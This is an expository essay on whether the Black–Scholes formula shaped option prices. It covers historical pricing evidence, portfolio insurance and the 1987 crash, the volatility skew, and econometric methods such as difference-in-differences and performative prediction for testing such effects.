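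Sellers were much better at pricing options relative to one another. In the 1870s, a share whose realized volatility was 10% higher than another's typically had an implied volatility about 9.4% higher. For 20 shares between 2001 and 2004, the figure is 9.7%. Nineteenth-century sellers evidently understood that options on more volatile shares should cost more, and roughly how much more.

Implied volatilities differed across strike prices in the 1870s. They were sometimes higher for low-strike options and sometimes for high-strike options, much as in the shares Rubinstein studied a century later. Mixon did not calculate minimax errors, but his data would allow it, since a typical week's quotes for a share include a put with a strike price below the market price and a call with a strike price above it, both with the same expiry. Rubinstein's series has no measurement from before traders adopted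 the formula, and these errors would be the closest substitute.

The next evidence, from Johannesburg, is a 2006 study by Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh of newspaper quotes for call options on South African shares from 1908 to 1911, and of 15 warrants from 1908 to 1922. Chambers and Saleuddin calculated that the options cost about 1.5 times the formula's value and the warrants about 1.6 times, leaving out two warrants that were easy to price because they were almost certain to pay off. Nearly four-fifths of the options were too expensive.

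Chambers and Saleuddin's own sample consists of 135 trades that Keynes made in three-month options on tin and copper. The average error was 15%, but tin options were about 30% too expensive and copper options were about 7% too cheap. Implied volatility on tin averaged 18.1%, while tin's actual volatility over the life of the options was 13.9%. Chambers and Saleuddin suggest that dealers charged extra for tin options because speculators often manipulated the metal's price.

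| Study | Options | Price as a multiple of the formula's value |
|---|---|---|
| Kairys and Valerio | American shares, 1873–75 | 2 to 4 |
| Mixon | American shares, 1873–75 | 2 |
| Moore and Juh | South African shares, 1908–11 | 1.5 |
| Moore and Juh | South African warrants, 1908–22 | 1.6 |
| Chambers and Saleuddin | Tin and copper, 1921–31 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Mixon | American shares, 2001–04 | 1.1 |

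The multiples are Chambers and Saleuddin's estimates. They also give percentage errors, but these understate how overpriced the older share options were relative to the formula, because they are calculated as a fraction of the price the buyer paid. An option priced at double the formula's value has an error of 50% by this measure, although its price is 100% above that value.

The share quotes have a more serious weakness, because they are prices advertised in New York and Johannesburg newspapers and may never have led to a trade. Mixon reads the New York ones as asking prices for small customers, whom brokers allowed to buy options but not to write them. Some of the overpricing may therefore be a retail markup. Keynes's prices come from real trades between his broker and competing dealers on the London Metal Exchange, but they are the prices one large, sophisticated customer could get.

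### How traders managed without it

Keynes's options all had a strike price equal to the current futures price, and for such options the formula nearly reduces to a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 0.4\,S\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

With the time to expiry fixed at three months, the formula's price for the option is a constant fraction of the asset's price times its volatility. Dealers charged more when the metal's price had been moving more, which could bring them close to the formula. Volatility over the previous three months accounted for 64% of the variation in the implied volatility of Keynes's options.

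People outside the metals trade knew this too. Charles Castelli, a London broker, wrote in 1877 that options cost more when the share's price fluctuated violently. Early in the 20th century, Leonard Higgins proposed a numerical rule for pricing straddles, which combine a put and a call, based on how far the underlying price had typically moved in the past. Chambers and Saleuddin tried a version of his rule on Keynes's trades and found that it fitted worse than Black–Scholes, so the dealers' judgement was better than the best published rule.

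Traders also knew something about hedging. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1902 that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered. Half is close to the formula's ratio for a short-dated call with a strike price near the market price. But a seller who buys half the shares and doesn't adjust the holding is exposed if the price then moves far. The theory showed how to keep adjusting it.

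Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb go further in a 2011 article, whose title says that traders use sophisticated heuristics and "never the Black–Scholes–Merton formula". They credit Bachelier and Thorp with the method traders actually use. Their evidence comes from the history of methods, mainly in the mid-twentieth century, rather than from a sample of prices. Chambers and Saleuddin found no sign that dealers in the 1920s knew Bachelier's work, so it is a poor explanation for the prices Keynes paid. Traders also bought Black's sheets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they never use the formula. There is better support for the weaker claim that traders could get close to the formula's prices without using it.

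### The fall in prices in 1973

The rival explanation for Chicago is that option prices would have moved toward the formula anyway, as the new exchange made trading cheaper and brought in more sellers. The London metals market gives this explanation some support. Dealers there competed with each other and could hedge by selling futures, which required only a promise to deliver metal later, not borrowed shares. With these advantages, their prices came about as close to the formula's values as modern traders' prices do, even though they didn't have the formula. In Johannesburg, where short selling was very rare, option prices were much further from the formula's values.

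Mixon's data on McDonald's options strengthen the rival account. Implied volatility exceeded realized volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the Chicago exchange opened and by an average of 1.2 points afterward. Mixon found no sign of a fall in the years before the opening, when word of the formula was starting to spread. Most of the fall came soon after the opening, before the margin relief, the Texas Instruments calculator advertised as able to do Black–Scholes sums, and Black's 1975 introduction to his price service.

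The series covers one share, and its two halves aren't strictly comparable. The prices before the opening come from dealers' newspaper advertisements, and the later ones are exchange prices. Part of the 15-point fall might be the difference between a dealer's retail price and a market price, which would have appeared on the first day of any exchange.

Competition among sellers, rather than liquidity itself, probably lowered option prices in Chicago. Sellers had previously been few enough to charge a great deal for taking on the risk. Mixon cites research by Brenner, Eldor and Hauser, who found that options are cheaper when they are hard to resell, so more liquidity should have raised prices.

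Mixon nevertheless concludes that this was Barnesian performativity, because prices dropped toward the formula's as soon as the exchange opened. That doesn't follow from his own findings, because he attributes the drop mainly to the exchange, which could have brought prices closer to the formula's without anyone using the formula. The drop counts as an effect of the formula only if the exchange, or the people writing options on it, depended on the formula from the beginning. For the exchange, the evidence of that is largely Rissman's recollection.

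The formula better explains how the prices of options on the same share became consistent with each other. Keynes's trades can't settle whether traders could have achieved this without the formula, because every option he bought or sold had its strike price at the market price. The McDonald's series follows one option at a time, so it doesn't show how prices differed between strike prices. If Galai was right that early Chicago prices fitted the formula worse than New York's had, the general level of prices may have fallen in 1973 while the prices of individual options were still inconsistent with each other. Spreading is the kind of trading that would have corrected this, and the sheets were in use by the time Rubinstein's data begin in August 1976.

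In that case, traders' use of the formula would explain only the fall in errors across strike prices, from an unknown level to around 2% over about three years. The exchange probably contributed more than the formula to the much larger fall in the general cost of options.

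## Why the fit broke after 1987 and what the break shows

Market makers used option theory for spreading, but fund managers also used it for portfolio insurance, which may have helped drive option prices away from the formula again.

### Portfolio insurance

An investor can insure a share by buying a put option on it. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* gives the example of a share trading at $35 and a put with a strike price of $30. However far the share falls, the investor can still sell it for $30. Protecting a portfolio with puts is expensive, but in 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, realized that investors could make something similar themselves. The derivation of the formula shows how to reproduce an option by holding the right amounts of shares and cash and adjusting them as the share price moves. A put made this way is called a synthetic put, and it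 is the basis of portfolio insurance.

Suppose an investor owns a million of the $35 shares and wants the protection for a year. With a volatility of 20% and no interest, the formula prices the puts at about 82 cents each, or $820,000 in total. To make them instead, the investor does the following:

1. Calculate how much the put gains when the share falls by $1. At a share price of $35, it gains about 19 cents.
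2. Sell 19% of the shares, which is about 192,000, and keep the money in cash. For small moves, the remaining 808,000 shares now gain and lose as much as a million shares and a million puts would together.
3. Repeat the calculation whenever the share price moves. Sell more shares if it has fallen, and buy some back if it has risen.

If the price falls quickly, so that almost the whole year still remains, the formula requires these holdings:

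| Share price | Shares held | Shares sold since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 808,000 | |
| $33 | 718,000 | 90,000 |
| $31 | 604,000 | 114,000 |
| $29 | 472,000 | 132,000 |
| $27 | 335,000 | 137,000 |

Each $2 fall requires a larger sale than the one before. If the price keeps falling, the investor ends up with almost nothing but cash and has little left to lose. The protection costs money because the investor keeps selling after falls and buying back after rises. If the formula's assumptions hold, this cost comes to about 82 cents, the formula's price for the put, so the strategy saves money only if real puts sell for more than that.

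### Many sellers at once

One investor can probably hedge without moving the market, but the formula assumes that any number of investors can. In *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences*, Bouchaud (2023) calls the effect of hedging on prices an essential ingredient that the model leaves out.

A rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that insured funds own 3% of all shares. In the middle of the table, a 1% fall in price makes an insured fund sell about 2% of the shares it is protecting, so a 1% fall in the whole market leads to sales of about 0.06% of all shares. Let $m$ be the percentage by which prices fall when investors sell 1% of all shares. The sales then lower prices by a further $0.06m$ percent, which leads to more sales, and so on. An initial fall of $x$ percent grows to

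$$x + (0.06m)\,x + (0.06m)^2\,x + \dots = \frac{x}{1 - 0.06m}$$

provided that $0.06m$ is less than 1.

If $m$ is 1, an initial fall of 5% grows to only 5.3%. If $m$ is 10, it grows to 12.5%. If $m$ is above about 17, each round of selling is larger than the last, and prices keep falling until other buyers step in or the insurers stop selling. Whether portfolio insurance is harmless or disastrous therefore depends mostly on how far a given amount of selling moves the market.

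The fall can also be sudden. Portfolio insurers often adjusted their positions daily, so after a bad day many could have large sell orders to place the next morning. Buyers who couldn't tell these orders from sales by people with bad news might wait or bid much less. The price could then drop a long way between one trade and the next, which the formula rules out, leaving no chance to adjust the hedge.

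### The crash of 19 October 1987

On Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, its worst day ever. The S&P 500 fell 20%, and two-month futures on it, which portfolio insurers mainly used for their selling, fell 29%. Under the formula's assumptions, at a volatility of 20% a year, a 29% fall in one day is about 27 standard deviations, and Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein put its probability at $10^{-160}$.

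The larger fall in futures suggests only weakly that much of the selling came from portfolio insurers, because an index is calculated from the last prices at which its shares traded, and in a panic some of those prices are out of date. Leland's recollection is stronger evidence. He recalled that his advisory firm's futures trader warned that day that if he made all the sales the synthetic puts required, prices would "go to zero". By then the hedging calculation required trades that the market couldn't absorb.

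The main argument against blaming portfolio insurance for the crash is that insurers sold too little. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most associated with the technique, pointed out in 1988 that insurers' sales on the day of the crash came to only 0.2% of the value of American shares. For these sales to cause a 20% fall, $m$ would have to be 100. Merton Miller objected in 1991 that no study of how share prices respond to sales supported an effect close to that size. Most studies had found that selling 1% of a company's shares lowered the price by less than 1%.

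These studies covered individual companies, and a whole market may behave differently, as Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) argue in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They start from more than 400,000 trades in individual shares, made when institutions moved portfolios from one manager to another. They adjust for the faster pace of trading in the whole market, where one day is equivalent to many days of trading in a single share. Selling half a day's usual volume of index futures is therefore like selling half the daily volume of one share for many days in a row, which would move the price much further than one day of such selling.

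By this method, the insurers' sales in the 1987 crash should have lowered prices by 16.77%, compared with 0.63% by the conventional estimate. Kyle and Obizhaeva put the actual decline at 32%, more than any of the one-day falls above, so the sales would account for about half of it.

Their method is too imprecise for the exact figure to be reliable. For the crash of 1929 it predicts a fall of 46%, against an actual 25%. For the sales by the French bank Société Générale in 2008, it predicts a fall of 10.8%, against an actual 9.4%. It does badly on two much briefer crashes. In one of these, three days after the 1987 crash, it predicts a fall of 6% from large sales attributed to George Soros, but futures fell by 22%. The conventional estimates, however, are far too low in all five cases, so the small size of the insurers' sales is not a good reason to dismiss them as a cause of the crash.

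No one has found news bad enough to explain the crash. Some people had predicted how it might happen. Months earlier, the SEC had published a study of how sales by portfolio insurers could set off a cascade, and on the day of the crash academics were holding a conference on a possible "market meltdown" caused by such sales.

Portfolio insurers sell in response to falls, so something else must have started the 1987 crash. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller 1988) treats the technique as one factor among others. Bouchaud writes that indiscriminate use of the model "considerably amplified" the crash, while MacKenzie and Bamford say it is hard to be certain how much portfolio insurance contributed. Portfolio insurance probably amplified the crash, given Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate and the lack of news, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

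### The volatility skew

After the crash, index options with low strike prices came to have higher implied volatilities than those with high strike prices, a pattern called the volatility skew. A put with a strike price far below the current index, which pays off only in a large fall, therefore costs more than the formula predicts from the volatility implied by options with higher strikes. By 1992 the skew had produced the large minimax errors that Rubinstein measured.

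*The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* (Derman and Kani, 1994) reports the same slope in S&P 500 options with 47 days to expiry in January 1994. *Option Implied Risk-Neutral Distributions and Implied Binomial Trees* (Jackwerth, 1999) describes it as the general pattern in American index options since the crash. The slope was steeper for options close to expiry, and on some days the implied volatilities levelled off at very low strike prices or rose again at very high ones. MacKenzie and Bamford wrote in 2018 that the flat lines had still not come back. By then the skew had lasted more than twice as long as the period from the Chicago exchange's opening to the crash.

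The skew also appears in index options in Japan, Germany and Britain, according to research by Tompkins that Jackwerth cites. Options on individual shares often have a gentler slope. For currency options, implied volatility is often higher at both low and high strike prices. This makes sense if option prices reflect the jumps that traders worry about. The sudden moves that people fear in a share index are mostly downward, but a currency can jump in either direction, since a fall in one currency is a rise in the other.

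### Fear of crashes, or the formula's own use

Rubinstein suggested that the crash had changed how investors saw index options, and called the result "crash-o-phobia". The index fell by about 20% and implied volatilities typically tripled or quadrupled, so investors who had bought puts with strike prices well below the index and held them through the crash made very large profits.

For example, suppose the index stands at 100 and a put with a strike price of 90 has 170 days to run. With an implied volatility of 18% and no interest, the put costs $1.26. If the index drops to 80 overnight, its value rises to $10.94. If its implied volatility also triples, its value rises to $18.05, more than fourteen times the original price. Sellers of such puts lost what the buyers gained. The Federal Reserve had to rescue First Options, the largest member firm of the clearinghouse that guarantees American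 exchange-traded options. Sellers understandably charged more for these puts afterwards.

The skew counts as counterperformativity only if use of the formula caused the crash or made it bad enough to change how people priced options. Fear alone isn't enough, because a war or a banking failure could have caused an equally bad crash, and option sellers would presumably have learned the same lesson from it. In that case, the formula would have had nothing to do with the skew.

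The two explanations are compatible, since portfolio insurance could have deepened the crash and the crash could then have frightened option sellers. The evidence that the crash frightened them is fairly good, but it is unclear whether it would have done so without portfolio insurance. If Kyle and Obizhaeva's figure is roughly right, prices might have fallen by about 15% without the insurers' sales, and nobody knows whether a fall of that size would have produced a lasting skew. The foreign evidence doesn't settle this, because one would expect a skew in Tokyo if the fear spread from New York, whatever had caused the crash there.

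Portfolio insurance may also have contributed to the skew more directly. Investors had just seen that a synthetic put could fail when they most needed it, which gave them a reason to buy real ones. That demand would have raised the prices of low-strike puts even if nobody's estimate of the chance of a crash had changed. Records of who bought index puts before and after October 1987 could show whether former users of portfolio insurance were among the main buyers.

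### Three mechanisms of counterperformativity

MacKenzie and Bamford describe the 1987 crash as a possible case of a mechanism that can also occur with other pricing formulas. Traders hedge many kinds of derivatives by buying and selling the underlying asset in amounts calculated from a model. Sometimes they have to sell more and more as the price falls, or buy more and more as it rises. Traders call this a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for the rate at which the size of the hedge changes as the price moves. If the hedges are large enough, this trading produces price movements that are nearly impossible according to the model.

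A model can also fail because people game it. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies used models to rate securities backed by mortgages and other debts, and let the banks that built the securities download the software. Suppose a bank finds two pools of loans that would both get the top rating, one paying 6% and the other 7%. It will choose the second, because the extra interest makes the security more profitable. But loans usually pay more because they are riskier, so the bank has in effect searched for risks that the model misses. Some banks changed the pool and reran the software until they got the rating they wanted, and some computer systems did this automatically.

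The ratings stayed broadly stable while the loans behind them got worse. Subprime mortgage securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that Standard & Poor's had assumed in its 2006 model. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the assumptions were defensible given past experience, and that gaming them made such bad securities possible. But house prices also collapsed, which would have increased defaults even in honestly chosen pools, so gaming can't explain the whole gap.

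Their remaining mechanism is deliberate. The Options Clearing Corporation, the clearinghouse mentioned above, requires firms to deposit money, called margin, to cover possible losses. If it calculates margin with a model based on the bell curve, one extreme day can raise the requirement sharply. Suppose a share moves by 1% a day for 99 days and by 20% on the hundredth. The estimated standard deviation of its daily moves rises from 1% to about 2.2%, so a margin requirement proportional to the standard deviation more than doubles overnight. Firms that can't find the money have to sell, which may make the market more volatile.

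The clearinghouse switched to a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s, in which extreme moves are much more common. One bad day hardly changes the estimates from such a model, so it doesn't set off a sudden demand for cash. By assuming that extreme events were likely, the clearinghouse aimed to make them less likely. MacKenzie's fieldwork and an interview with someone who worked there show what the clearinghouse intended, but not whether the change worked.

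### Whether the formula was simply correct

One objection is that traders were only learning the correct prices. MacKenzie replies that option prices continued to depart from the model's after 1987. If traders had learned the correct prices by 1986, they should have gone back to them once the panic passed.

The reply assumes that the correct price stayed the same, but it may have changed. The formula is right only if share prices don't jump. If sudden large falls became more likely during the 1980s, low-strike puts became more valuable, and competent traders would have followed the formula while it was right and abandoned it when it no longer was. On this version of the objection, we would expect the skew to last. Rubinstein also includes jumps in his list of ways the model can fail, because they destroy the hedging argument on which the formula rests and make an option's price depend partly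 on how much investors dislike risk.

Whether the objection holds then depends on why jumps became more likely. If portfolio insurance made them more likely, people's use of the formula had changed the correct price, which is counterperformativity. If something else did, such as faster trading or more borrowing, the objection holds.

Alternatively, the correct price may never have changed. Crashes had always been possible, as everyone knew from 1929. If so, the formula was already wrong in 1986, when index option prices fitted it almost perfectly. Traders would have been sharing a mistake, and the formula is an obvious candidate for its source.

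The way traders talked about options makes this more plausible. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago options firm set up in 1977, a manager held morning meetings and told traders to buy volatility or to buy it less aggressively. People who think of a share as having a single volatility will tend to see any difference in volatility between strike prices as a mispricing to trade away. But traders who had never heard of the formula might also have underpriced crash protection after decades without a crash like 1929's, so a shared mistake doesn't prove that the formula was responsible.

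Rubinstein's daily prices for 1987 could help tell these two accounts apart. If traders were tracking a growing risk of a crash, the skew should have appeared gradually during 1987, as portfolio insurance grew and warnings about it spread, but if they learned from the crash itself, it should have appeared in late October.

Rubinstein also raised the possibility that the formula was still right after the crash and the market was wrong. If so, investors could have made large profits between 1988 and 1992 by selling low-strike index options and buying high-strike ones. He didn't test this because he was confident the market was too efficient to leave such profits available.

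Even if someone did find profits from selling puts, they would be weak evidence that the puts were overpriced. In the example above, a crash costs the seller of the put about $16.80. If sellers charge 50 cents more than the formula's price, they break even if a crash hits about one put in 34. For someone who sells one 170-day put after another, that is roughly one crash every 16 years. This seller would probably make money over any five-year period without a crash, even if the higher price was fair.

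Some traders learned from the formula, which weakens the learning story regardless of the crash. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had arranged for Scholes and his colleague Robert Merton to supply theoretical prices in time for the Chicago exchange's opening in April 1973. On the first day, calls traded at 30–40% above the model's values. Gladstein phoned Scholes and told him his model was a joke. Scholes checked and assured him it was right, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced calls.

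This is one man's recollection, but it shows that at least one professional was trading on the formula before Black's sheets became widespread. It also suggests that the formula could be correct even as its use moved prices. Gladstein sold calls because he had the model, and his sales would have lowered their prices whether or not the model was right. We don't know how much longer the same change would have taken without the model.

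### Brisset's objection

Brisset argues in *On Performativity* (2017) that the model never became self-fulfilling. He takes the 1987 crash as empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model. On this view, *Constructing a market, performing theory* was wrong to conclude that traders' use of the model had made option prices correspond to it.

Traders' use of the formula could bring option prices into line with one another, but it did nothing to make share prices move without jumps, as the theory assumes they do. Mandelbrot had already argued in the 1960s that extreme price moves are far more common than the bell curve allows. Option prices could therefore match the formula only until a large enough jump reminded people that the formula left jumps out.

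But the crash can't prove that the theory had never fitted. If portfolio insurance caused much of the fall, the crash was partly a product of the theory's use, so it is weaker evidence of how share prices behaved before anyone used the theory. Mandelbrot's argument supports Brisset better because it came before the formula.

Brisset also sets a higher standard than MacKenzie's account needs. A self-fulfilling model would presumably have to make its assumptions true and keep them true, but Barnesian performativity can be partial or temporary. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that nobody could create a literal Black–Scholes world, if only because trading costs never fell to zero. Rubinstein distinguishes the model from the formula, which people can justify on other grounds, so option prices could match the formula in 1986 even though the market didn't satisfy the model's assumptions.

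Brisset is therefore persuasive about the assumptions but much less so about option prices. If use of the formula reduced the differences in implied volatility between strike prices for ten years, it had a real effect on the market, even though that effect ended in 1987. The crash doesn't show whether the formula had this effect.

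## What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Option prices could have moved toward the formula for reasons unrelated to its use, so the size of the movement doesn't show how much the formula contributed. A researcher also has to estimate how far prices would have moved without it. The usual method is to follow, over the same period, a second group of actors who did not adopt the formula.

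### The test as an equation

Let $D(i,t)$ be the gap for actor $i$ at time $t$, and let $A(i,t)$ equal 1 if the actor has adopted the model by then and 0 if not. The test is

$$D(i,t) = a_i + b_t + \beta A(i,t) + u(i,t)$$

Here $a_i$ is the actor's usual gap, $b_t$ is any change at time $t$ that affects every actor equally, and $u(i,t)$ is whatever remains. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average amount by which adopting the model changes an adopter's gap. A negative $\beta$ indicates Barnesian performativity, and a positive $\beta$ indicates counterperformativity.

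When one group adopts the model between two periods and the other group doesn't, the estimate of $\beta$ is the change in the adopters' gap minus the change in the other group's gap. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose eight trading firms price options, and four of them adopt a formula:

| | Average gap before | Average gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 cents | 4 cents | −6 cents |
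| Other firms | 12 cents | 9 cents | −3 cents |

The other firms' gap fell by 3 cents without the formula, so the estimate of $\beta$ is −3 cents. A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 6-cent fall to the formula. The Chicago evidence is like the top row alone, without its first figure.

The estimate is right only if the adopters' gap would also have fallen by 3 cents without the formula. This is the parallel trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the assumption allows adopters to start from a different level, as they do here, but not to be on a different trend.

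Comparing adopters with non-adopters assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the model. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe what the adopters would have done without it. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often lack the data to detect a difference in trends, and that relying on a study only when it passes such a check can distort its results further.

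Suppose the adopters' average gap was 2 cents larger than the other firms' two years before adoption, 1 cent larger one year before, and equal just before adoption. A year after adoption, it was 1 cent smaller. Under parallel trends, the two would have stayed equal without the formula, so the formula narrowed the adopters' gap by 1 cent. But if the earlier trend would have continued anyway, the formula had no effect. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops estimates that carry the earlier trend forward, and points out that every such method extrapolates in some way.

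A more cautious researcher could assume only that the groups would not have drifted apart faster after adoption than before. In the example, that allows a drift of up to 1 cent in either direction, so the formula could have had no effect or caused a narrowing of up to 2 cents.

### Spillovers and adoption dates

The equation also assumes that one actor's adoption doesn't affect another actor's gap, which is almost certainly false within a single market. If half the traders on a floor use the formula and push a call to its theoretical price, the other half trade at that price too. Both groups' gaps close by the same amount, so the estimate of $\beta$ is zero even though the formula caused the entire change.

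Comparing separate exchanges, or options on different shares, reduces this problem, but it leaves fewer units, which makes it harder to rule out chance.

A wrong adoption date causes a different error. Gladstein had the formula's prices when the Chicago exchange opened, so a researcher who dated adoption from the arrival of Black's sheets would count his earlier trading as pre-adoption. If such early users had already narrowed the gap, the baseline gap would be too small, and so would the estimated effect. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a way to check how much a result depends on both early reactions and unequal trends.

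Actors often adopt a model at different times, and a standard regression can then badly misestimate the effect of adoption. Suppose two firms both start with a gap of 10 cents. The early firm adopts after the first year, and its gap falls to 8 cents in the second year and 4 cents in the third. The late firm adopts after the second year, and its gap stays at 10 cents in the second year and falls to 8 in the third. Between the second and third years, the late firm's gap falls by 2 cents less than the early firm's. Comparing the two firms over that period therefore makes it look as if adoption widened the late firm's gap by 2 cents, although it narrowed the gap at both firms.

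Roth and colleagues use the term "forbidden" for comparisons between actors who have both already adopted, and show that a regression that includes them can even give an effect the wrong sign. The solution is to compare each new adopter only with actors who haven't adopted yet. Here, that means the second year, when the early firm's gap fell by 2 cents and the late firm's didn't change.

### Causes shared by adoption and convergence

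Something else may lead actors to adopt a model and also move them toward its predictions. For example, cheaper computing made theoretical prices easier to produce and lowered the cost of trading. If it helped every firm equally, $b_t$ accounts for it. But a large firm with its own computers may have gained more and also been more likely to adopt the formula. In that case, the estimate of $\beta$ includes the effect of the computers.

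The best comparison group is one that the model didn't reach but the other cause did, such as any options that traded on the same floor at the same commissions but were on shares that Black's sheets left out.

Researchers can also check whether more exposure produces more convergence. If the sheets mattered, the gap should have closed furthest for shares whose traders relied on them most. But the keenest users of a new tool may also be the traders who would learn fastest without it, so this check is much more convincing when something irrelevant determines exposure, such as how many shares fit on a printed page.

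### Models that already fit

Actors may also adopt a model because it already describes what they do, in which case their movement toward the model caused the adoption. For example, a firm that has decided to hedge all its options has a good reason to buy software based on Black–Scholes, but its prices might have moved toward the formula whichever software it bought.

Work on machine learning helps to separate the two directions. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If $P(\theta)$ is the distribution of outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the model's error on an outcome $z$, the model's performative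 risk is its average error on the outcomes its own use brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model would do better. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes, and if $\varepsilon$ is zero, the predictions do not affect the distribution.

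Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In the case that leans toward heads, the model predicts heads with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta$, and the true probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if nobody uses a model. Someone who notices this and predicts 60% raises the true probability to 63%. When they revise the prediction to 63%, the true probability rises to 63.9%, and so on until both settle at about 64.3%, where the model is stable.

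An observer who arrives at that point sees a model that is exactly right. The data would look the same if the coin had always landed heads 64.3% of the time and the model had no effect on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there can't refute the model. They say a model can predict well through learning, where it fits the world as it is, or through steering, where its use changes the world to make prediction easier. A good fit after adoption can come from either.

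The optimal model in this example predicts 75%, but using it raises the true probability only to 67.5%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230), because using it makes the coin less random. A convergence test should therefore compare predicted and actual frequencies, since the errors on individual outcomes can shrink while the gap between those frequencies grows.

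*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework compares one model in use with another and leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model. The framework therefore doesn't by itself define the effect that a convergence test is meant to measure.

One way to detect that case is to see what happens when people stop using the model. If the coin goes back to 60%, the predictions had moved it, but if it stays at 64.3%, the model had probably just been right. After 1987, option prices moved away from the formula while traders went on using it, so that break was not a reversal of this kind.

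When actors abandon a model, a reversal of its apparent effect is stronger evidence than the lack of one, because habits and software can outlast the decision to adopt it. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) lists permanent adoption among the assumptions shared by the methods it compares, so a study of actors who abandon a model needs a different method.

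### The speed at which prices approach a model

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, put the feedback directly into an equation for prices:

$$ds_t = \varepsilon\,(r_t - s_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the market price, $r_t$ is the value implied by the models that traders use, and $\sigma\,dW_t$ is random movement. The feedback parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how fast the price tends to move toward the models' value. If the price starts at $100, the models' value stays at $104, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 per day, the expected gap falls from $4 to $2.43 after one day and $1.47 after two. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the models have no effect on the price and the expected gap stays at $4.

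Market data can yield a positive $\varepsilon$ without performativity, because if the models value the asset well, traders who have never heard of them will also push the price toward $r_t$. The speed of approach is informative about performativity when it changes with a model's use, for example if it rises after traders adopt one model and doesn't rise for a rival that nobody uses. Kleitsikas and colleagues support their theory with simulations in which they choose $\varepsilon$ themselves, so its size in any real market remains unknown.

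### Adjustable predictions and new measurements

A gap can also close because the prediction changed. In the coin example, the forecaster's revisions closed part of the gap. A researcher can cause the same problem by adjusting a model to fit each period's data, and a model with enough free parameters will appear to fit any behaviour. Black–Scholes with a separate volatility for each strike price is an extreme case.

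The remedy is to fix the predictions before looking at the later data. That includes writing down the parameter values, or the rule for setting them, and how much narrowing will count as convergence. The minimax error doesn't depend on an assumed volatility, so it needs no rule for setting one.

A change in how researchers measure the gap can have the same effect. Suppose options are typically mispriced by 3 cents, and out-of-date share prices add an unrelated error of 4 cents. The typical measured gap is then 5 cents, because independent errors combine as $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}$. If an exchange begins to record option and share prices at the same moment, the measured gap falls to 3 cents, even if traders behave exactly as before. Adoption and better records may well come at the same time, since a growing market has more use for both.

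Researchers should apply one measure to the whole period where they can. As a placebo, they can also measure the gap between the data and a rival model that nobody adopted. Better records should narrow the gaps to both models, so only extra narrowing toward the adopted model is evidence that its use mattered. The placebo's predictions have to differ clearly from the adopted model's, which rules out Bachelier's formula for short-dated options near the money.

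### Ninety-seven publication dates

Black and Scholes published one formula at one time, so its effects are hard to separate from everything else that happened in the 1970s. Studies of share returns offer a much better test, because researchers have published many findings over several decades.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that 80 published studies had linked to later share returns, such as a company's size or its shares' recent performance. For each one, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares that should do best and sold short the fifth that should do worst. They then followed its returns through three periods:

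| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each portfolio with its own earlier record, so they differ slightly from those implied by the average returns.

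The middle period makes the design useful. Researchers who try many characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by luck, and that predictive power should disappear in new data whether or not anyone reads the study. Any further decline after publication needs another explanation, most obviously that investors read the study and traded on it.

Some investors see a study before it appears in a journal, so their trading may explain part of the 26%. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that statistical bias could explain and the remaining 32 percentage points as the least that publication contributed.

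Their year-by-year estimates suggest that the bias may be smaller still. Returns due to luck should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, but average returns were almost unchanged in the first 12 months afterwards. Estimates for single years are noisy, though, and the split between bias and publication is not very stable. In a May 2013 draft, which used 82 characteristics, the two falls were about 10% and 35%.

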